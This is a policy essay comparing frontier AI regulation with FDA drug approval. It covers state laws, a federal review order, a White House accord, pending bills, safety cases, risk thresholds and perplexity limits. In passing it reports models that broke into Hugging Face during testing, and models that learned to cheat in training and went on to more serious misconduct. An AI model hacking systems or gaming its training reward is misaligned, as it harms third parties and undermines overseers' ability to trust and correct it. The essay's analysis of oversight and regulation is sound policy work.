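| Harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident | Same | Same | Significant effects on the market, health, safety, rights or society |
| Evidence owed | Framework and summaries of the company's own tests | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports |
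| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Power to remove a model | None | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

### The federal review

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 applies instead to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies with classified benchmarks of a model's abilities (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). A test of hacking skill measures a dangerous ability more directly than a count of training operations does. But because the benchmarks are classified, outside scientists cannot check whether they measure such abilities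 well.

Developers can let the government test such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners and then to the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The White House called off signing that draft over concerns that it would hold back American companies. The order states that its section on testing does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Hayes and colleagues found no penalty in the order for developers that decline testing, and no power to delay or block a release.

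Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the review is officially voluntary but has resulted in a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño reports that when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable came back weeks later with tighter limits, after private negotiations. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

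The administration bases its account on the order itself, which disclaims licensing and commits the government to working closely with industry so that secure technology reaches the market quickly. Both accounts can be accurate, because the disclaimer covers only the order's testing scheme, and the government stopped Fable with powers it already had under export law.

The case is weaker evidence for Londoño's further claim that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. He reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and they had assured it the model was safe. If so, the government restricted a company that had cooperated. That suggests passing the review offers little protection, but it doesn't show what would happen to a company that refused.

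Londoño dislikes the FDA's approach, but he thinks it has advantages over the White House's. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and companies know the process in advance. With Fable, the United States had something close to a drug regulator's veto over an AI model for a few weeks, but no published endpoint. Londoño writes that the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation, so outsiders could not tell why the model had been too dangerous or why it was then safe enough to return.

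### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The accord mentions hacking, biological and chemical risks, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

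The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
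| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Each company writes its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

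### Disclosure without a veto

All of these rules let a company release a frontier model when the evidence about it is inconclusive, whereas the FDA can keep a drug off the market in the same situation. Even the EU, which has the strongest powers, does not require approval before release. Its power to order a recall is closer to the FDA's power to withdraw a drug already on sale, and it would do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

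Supporters of the state laws think regulation should begin with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need. The current state of AI testing supports their view, because a law that required proof of safety would have to define what counts as proof, and scientists cannot yet do that for loss of control.

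Companies' disclosures are useful evidence only if officials can compare them. Drug regulators learned a great deal because they could require trials with agreed endpoints and control groups. California's SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, and remove trade secrets from what it publishes. A state official could read complete and honest reports from five developers and still not know which of their models is the most dangerous.

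## Proposals for rules a regulator could apply

The FDA refuses a drug if the company submits too little evidence, so the company bears the consequences of uncertainty. Under the AI rules now in force, the public mostly bears them. The main proposals for stricter rules would shift some of these consequences to developers, but they differ on what a developer should have to prove and what happens when it can't.

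### Approval before release

In *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador proposes approval regulation for only the largest AI projects. A developer would have to provide the required evidence and get permission before training a very large model and again before deploying it, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model after release. Officials would examine experiments on the finished model before deployment, much as the FDA examines trial results. Before training, there is no model to test, so they could judge only things like the developer's plans, security and predictions of what the model will be able to do.

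The difficulties Salvador acknowledges include deciding what criteria a model must meet before it is ready for deployment, and making experiments on models reliable enough to show that it meets them. His scheme therefore specifies when a regulator would decide, but leaves much of the basis for the decision to future research.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's oversight of new and complex medical devices in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposes that AI developers carry the burden of proof and that regulators inspect the underlying evidence themselves. Devices are in some ways a better precedent than pills, because many contain software that the manufacturer keeps changing. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer then needs new permission only for changes outside the plan. A similar arrangement could spare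 an AI regulator from reviewing every minor update, but it would require a way to tell which updates are minor.

The idea of requiring approval for AI models has moved from think-tank papers into proposed legislation in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules.

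| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer needs | Approval before release | A model that meets government safety standards | No binding federal safety standard |

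The MONITOR Act is the proposal closest to drug law. A developer would need a licence for each advanced model, so a gap in the evidence would normally keep the model off the market. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company to go ahead. Under a licensing law, a company would at least know in advance who decides and on what grounds.

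The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside the companies to examine a model before the developer used it, even internally. That timing matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Liability would cover some of the harms the tests missed, if investigators could trace them to a model. The sponsors' outline also includes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

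Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then, and tests designed when the bill passed would probably be far too easy.

The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports urged the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set safety standards, but the revised bill does not do that. The original version, from July, would have made large developers write, publish and follow their own frameworks. It also gave the regulator 180 days to write minimum requirements for those frameworks, rules for licensing the verifiers, and criteria for when a change to a model is substantial (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).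 To write those criteria, the regulator would have to decide which fine-tuned versions need new evidence, the question Carpenter raised.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of giving the government's own testers more money. It says that the necessary tests do not exist yet, and that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to invent them. At present the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. This is a good argument for more testers but a weaker one for private testers, because a verifier chosen and paid by a developer would have a reason not to disappoint its client.

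### Deadlines and silence

An approval rule can lose most of its effect if it lets developers proceed when the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal rules under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

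American drug law had the same weakness until 1962, because a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object in time. Congress then required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. Under that rule, a shortage of staff at the agency delays approvals instead of letting unsafe products onto the market.

Deadlines can affect the quality of a regulator's decisions even when it has a veto. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, an AI agency with a 30-day limit for its review and a test that takes five months to build would be in a much worse position than the FDA was.

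### What waiting costs

Keeping a good product off the market also does harm, and the people harmed seldom know it. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker took the tablets off general sale in 1975. Other drugs of the same type later saved many lives without damaging patients' eyes, so American caution probably led to some deaths and prevented some serious injuries.

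The best-known attempt to add up such costs is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He used the pattern of new drug introductions before 1962, when Congress began requiring proof that drugs worked, to predict how many would have reached the American market each year without the law. The actual number fell from roughly 40 a year to 16, while his prediction stayed near 40. He also found little sign that drugs introduced after the law were better than earlier ones, since doctors had already tended to abandon drugs that didn't work. He calculated that, on balance, the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

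Critics have disputed both halves of the calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the law cannot explain the whole decline. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell steeply in both countries, but about twice as much in the United States. This suggests the law reduced innovation, though by less than a simple before-and-after count implies.

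Peltzman's claim about ineffective drugs has held up less well. The 1962 law also led the FDA to re-examine products it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years, so the market had not removed them. Peltzman also did not count the value of the knowledge that compulsory trials produced, which later patients and rival companies could use.

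For AI, one can set out the trade-off in a line. A review is worth the delay if

(reduction in the chance of a disaster) × (deaths in the disaster) > (months of delay) × (lives the model would save each month)

Suppose a new model would speed up medical work enough to save 1,000 lives a month, and a three-month review would delay its release, so that 3,000 people die who would have been saved. If the disaster the review is meant to prevent would kill 10 million people, the review has to lower its probability by more than 0.03 percentage points to save more lives than the delay loses. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 20% will think that easy, while someone who puts it at 0.12%, for all models until 2100, will doubt that checking one model could achieve it. The formula therefore makes clear that they disagree about how much a review can reduce the risk, but it doesn't settle that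 disagreement.

Delaying a new model also does less harm if older models stay available, because patients lose only the benefits the new one adds. A regulator could reduce the harm further by letting hospitals and research groups use the model during the review.

Requiring approval may also protect large firms from smaller competitors. Thomas found in 1990 that FDA rules had severely reduced the research output of small American drug companies, while large ones lost little and gained from having fewer competitors. Training a frontier AI model already costs so much that very few companies do it, so a review costing a few million dollars probably wouldn't keep newcomers out. The cost could matter more to companies that adapt other developers' models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to limit the burden on smaller companies by letting the regulator raise the minimum computing power,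 revenue and spending at which the rules apply.

A regulator could shorten the wait by approving a model provisionally and requiring studies afterwards. But for drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they promised within five years. A provisional approval that expired on a fixed date would work better than a promise, because a company that failed to deliver the evidence would have to withdraw the model.

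### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Any approval scheme needs a standard that a model can fail. One such standard is a risk threshold, which sets how much expected harm is too much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, regards the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once every 5,000 years. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by almost the same number of casualties but sets no probability for it.

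A capability threshold is a limit on what a model may be able to do, at least without extra safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking is an example because it depends on whether a model can carry out certain attacks, not on how many people would try them.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They find risk thresholds more principled, because society cares about an AI system's capabilities only as far as they lead to harm. But risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capabilities. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators, not companies, should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable.

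A rough calculation shows how hard the middle step is. Suppose a government applied the British figure to a model's help with biological weapons, and that 50 people a year would attempt an attack with it. To keep the extra risk below 1 in 5,000 a year, the model could add no more than 4 in a million to each attacker's chance of success:

(1/5,000) ÷ 50 = 1/250,000

No trial can measure an increase that small. Even if none of the 77 novices with AI in Hong's laboratory trial had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 4% by the rule of three, almost 10,000 times the permitted increase. If there were 500 would-be attackers instead of 50, the permitted increase would be a tenth as large. Experts would therefore have to guess which test score corresponds to it.

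A capability threshold still depends implicitly on these guesses. Its practical advantage is that two laboratories can run the same test and compare results. With a risk threshold, a developer could choose a low estimate of the number of attackers in order to pass, and an official would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

The rule also has to cover inconclusive test results. In May 2025 Anthropic had not determined whether its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A regulator could require that response, so that a developer who wanted lighter safeguards would have to show that its model was below the threshold. The drawback is that as models improve, more of them fall into the uncertain range, and a precaution meant for a few becomes routine.

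### Safety cases

Fixed tests suit products whose dangers people understand. When the dangers are less well understood, engineers often use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator writes the case, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An inquiry led by Lord Cullen concluded that operators should have to show they had identified their own major hazards, because a list of detailed rules could not fit every platform.

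A developer might write a very short safety case about hacking as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the model, with its permitted tools, cannot break into a hospital network without human help |
| Argument | A model that cannot break into an easier network cannot break into a harder one, and the test network was easier than a typical hospital's |
| Evidence | The model failed all 60 attempts on the test network with its safeguards off |

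This layout makes the gaps easy to see. By the rule of three, the success rate could be as high as 5% (3/60), so the tests don't show that the model "cannot" succeed. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A reviewer would also ask how anyone knows that the network was easier than a hospital's, and whether the testers got the model's best performance.

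The developer would then have to weaken the claim, run more tests or add another argument, perhaps that its monitoring would catch an attacker after a few attempts. That second argument would need its own evidence. If the case relied on both arguments, the reviewer should ask whether one cause could make both fail, as one flood can disable two generators.

Missing evidence appears in a safety case as an unsupported claim, and the regulator can refuse the case for that reason without proving that the model is dangerous. This is the method's main attraction for AI. Officials do not need to know in advance every way a model could fail, and a company can argue for a new kind of safeguard before any rule mentions it. Anthropic's risk reports, with their numbered claims, already have some of this structure, and METR's reviews show what a critical reader can find in them.

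But an argument can be complete on paper and still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had accepted the aircraft's safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found it full of errors. Its writers had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company with a finished model and a launch date would be tempted to do the same. A regulator would need reviewers who have the skill and time to look for reasons to reject the case, and who don't depend on the developer for their next contract.

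### Hazard levels and an industry regulator

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, proposes a hazard scale for AI modelled on nuclear and biosafety levels. Such a scale is appealing because once officials agree on a system's level, they know which precautions it requires.

Biosafety levels set a laboratory's precautions for a microbe according to how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Level 1 covers microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and level 4 covers microbes such as Ebola, which staff handle in sealed suits with their own air supply. Under American guidelines, if a newly found microbe is closely related to one at level 4, laboratories should treat it as level 4 until they have enough data to move it down.

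The best-known nuclear scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, rates events from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one before. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were each rated 7. Experts need information about radiation and damage to rate an event, and Japan took a month to reach the final rating for Fukushima. The scale helps people describe accidents consistently, but they can't use it alone to decide whether to start a reactor.

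An AI scale would be easier to apply to accidents than to models. A microbe's properties are fairly stable, and a laboratory that receives a sample can look up its level. A model's hazard also depends on its setting, so officials would have to rate the model and setting together, and rate them again when either changed. The biosafety rule for unfamiliar relatives of known microbes could still be useful. Under it, a new model would start at the same level as the most capable model it resembled, and the developer would have to justify a lower one.

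Under one proposal, an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) would assign the levels. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

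Such a body could pay enough to hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies, and it could change its tests without waiting for Congress. Like FINRA, it could also demand documents and testimony from its members and bar people from the industry for refusing to supply them, even without proving another offence. No state AI law contains such a direct penalty for withholding evidence.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker on independence. FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can expel one without much effect on the rest. A body for frontier AI would have perhaps half a dozen important members, who would supply its money and much of its expertise, and expelling any of them would be a political event. FINRA's record also includes a serious failure in the case of Bernard Madoff, who had held senior posts at its predecessor. Examiners visited his brokerage but never uncovered his fraud,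 one of the largest in history. The arrangement for AI would depend heavily on a government agency that could overrule the body and run its own tests.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A simpler idea is to choose one number and limit how fast it changes. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want companies to agree on limits that change over time, and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They pointed to perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended shortly before, as a possible measure.

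Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

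They measure perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that predicts text better has usually learned more about the world, so perplexity tracks general ability. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commenter from METR points out that AI research is speeding up largely because companies get more out of the same computing power. Perplexity captures at least part of that improvement, which the computing thresholds in current laws miss.

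*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that each company commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. Missing evidence would therefore count against moving ahead. However, the companies would make these commitments individually, and the milestones still have to be defined. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

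Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve, which companies rarely do because it helps competitors, and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

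Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks, such as writing software and solving scientific problems, and is rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss does not measure its effects. The shift that Kaplan fears could make models less safe as well as harder to measure, since Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

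Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would not prevent. When perplexity stayed the same, freely downloadable models improved on an index of many benchmarks about 52% as fast as the best such models did overall, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a freeze on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

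A regulator would also have to measure how well each model predicts text. Models split text into fragments of different lengths, and longer fragments are harder to predict, so companies would have to report loss per character on the same passages. Those passages would have to stay secret, or a company could train on them. A regulator could arrange both and get a reliable score for each model, but would still need to know how dangerous a model with that score is.

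The SAFE AI Act has the same aim but is broader. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources they put into new models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which might in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. A limit on perplexity could then be one of several, and a company that shifted its effort to reinforcement learning could reach another.

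### Making evidence the duty

All of these schemes need better measurements than anyone has. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell conclude in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the first aim of regulation should be to produce better measurements. They object to the demand that governments wait for strong proof before acting. That demand favours harms that are familiar and easy to count over new or diffuse ones. It also rewards companies for keeping information to themselves, because they hold most of the evidence that would justify regulating them. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation, although their own scientists already knew a good deal about the harms.

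Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws that would uncover evidence about AI risks. Among other things, governments would register frontier models, require independent risk assessments and protect whistle-blowers. Developers would have to keep documentation, and a court could compare one company's records with its competitors' to judge whether it had taken reasonable care. Such a law would require a company to prove that it had looked for risks, not that its model was safe. A missing document would be a violation even if the model never hurt anyone.

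The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further. It would create a federal testing programme, and developers could not deploy an advanced system without taking part. The programme would give Congress empirical data for deciding later how to regulate AI. Drug regulators learned to recognise liver damage in roughly the same order, gathering evidence before they set standards.

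Companies could supply some of the evidence now. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk staff's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes to publish how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures are useful, and no test of a finished model could provide them. But if each company chose its own definitions, nobody could compare the figures, and a company could stop publishing them when they became embarrassing. A law requiring companies to publish the figures using common definitions would fix both problems.

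Such a reporting duty is hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A vague duty may also discourage testing. If a developer must report every dangerous ability it finds, but the law does not say which tests to run, the developer can comply most easily by running few tests.

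Opponents of early regulation reply that weak evidence can produce bad rules, and they can point to saccharin. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban it because rats that ate large amounts developed bladder cancer. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and many people with diabetes relied on it. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in people, and the warning requirement ended in 2000.

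Casper and colleagues could fairly answer that saccharin is a reason to be careful with bans, and that a duty to keep records or submit to tests does far less harm if the fear proves unfounded. After all, further research cleared saccharin. The objection still partly applies to evidence duties, because a test that the law requires tends to become the definition of safety. If lawmakers had written a trial like Hong's into a statute in early 2026, developers could have satisfied it with a result consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chances. A law could guard against this by requiring officials to state what each test can rule out, and by making each test expire unless they renew it.
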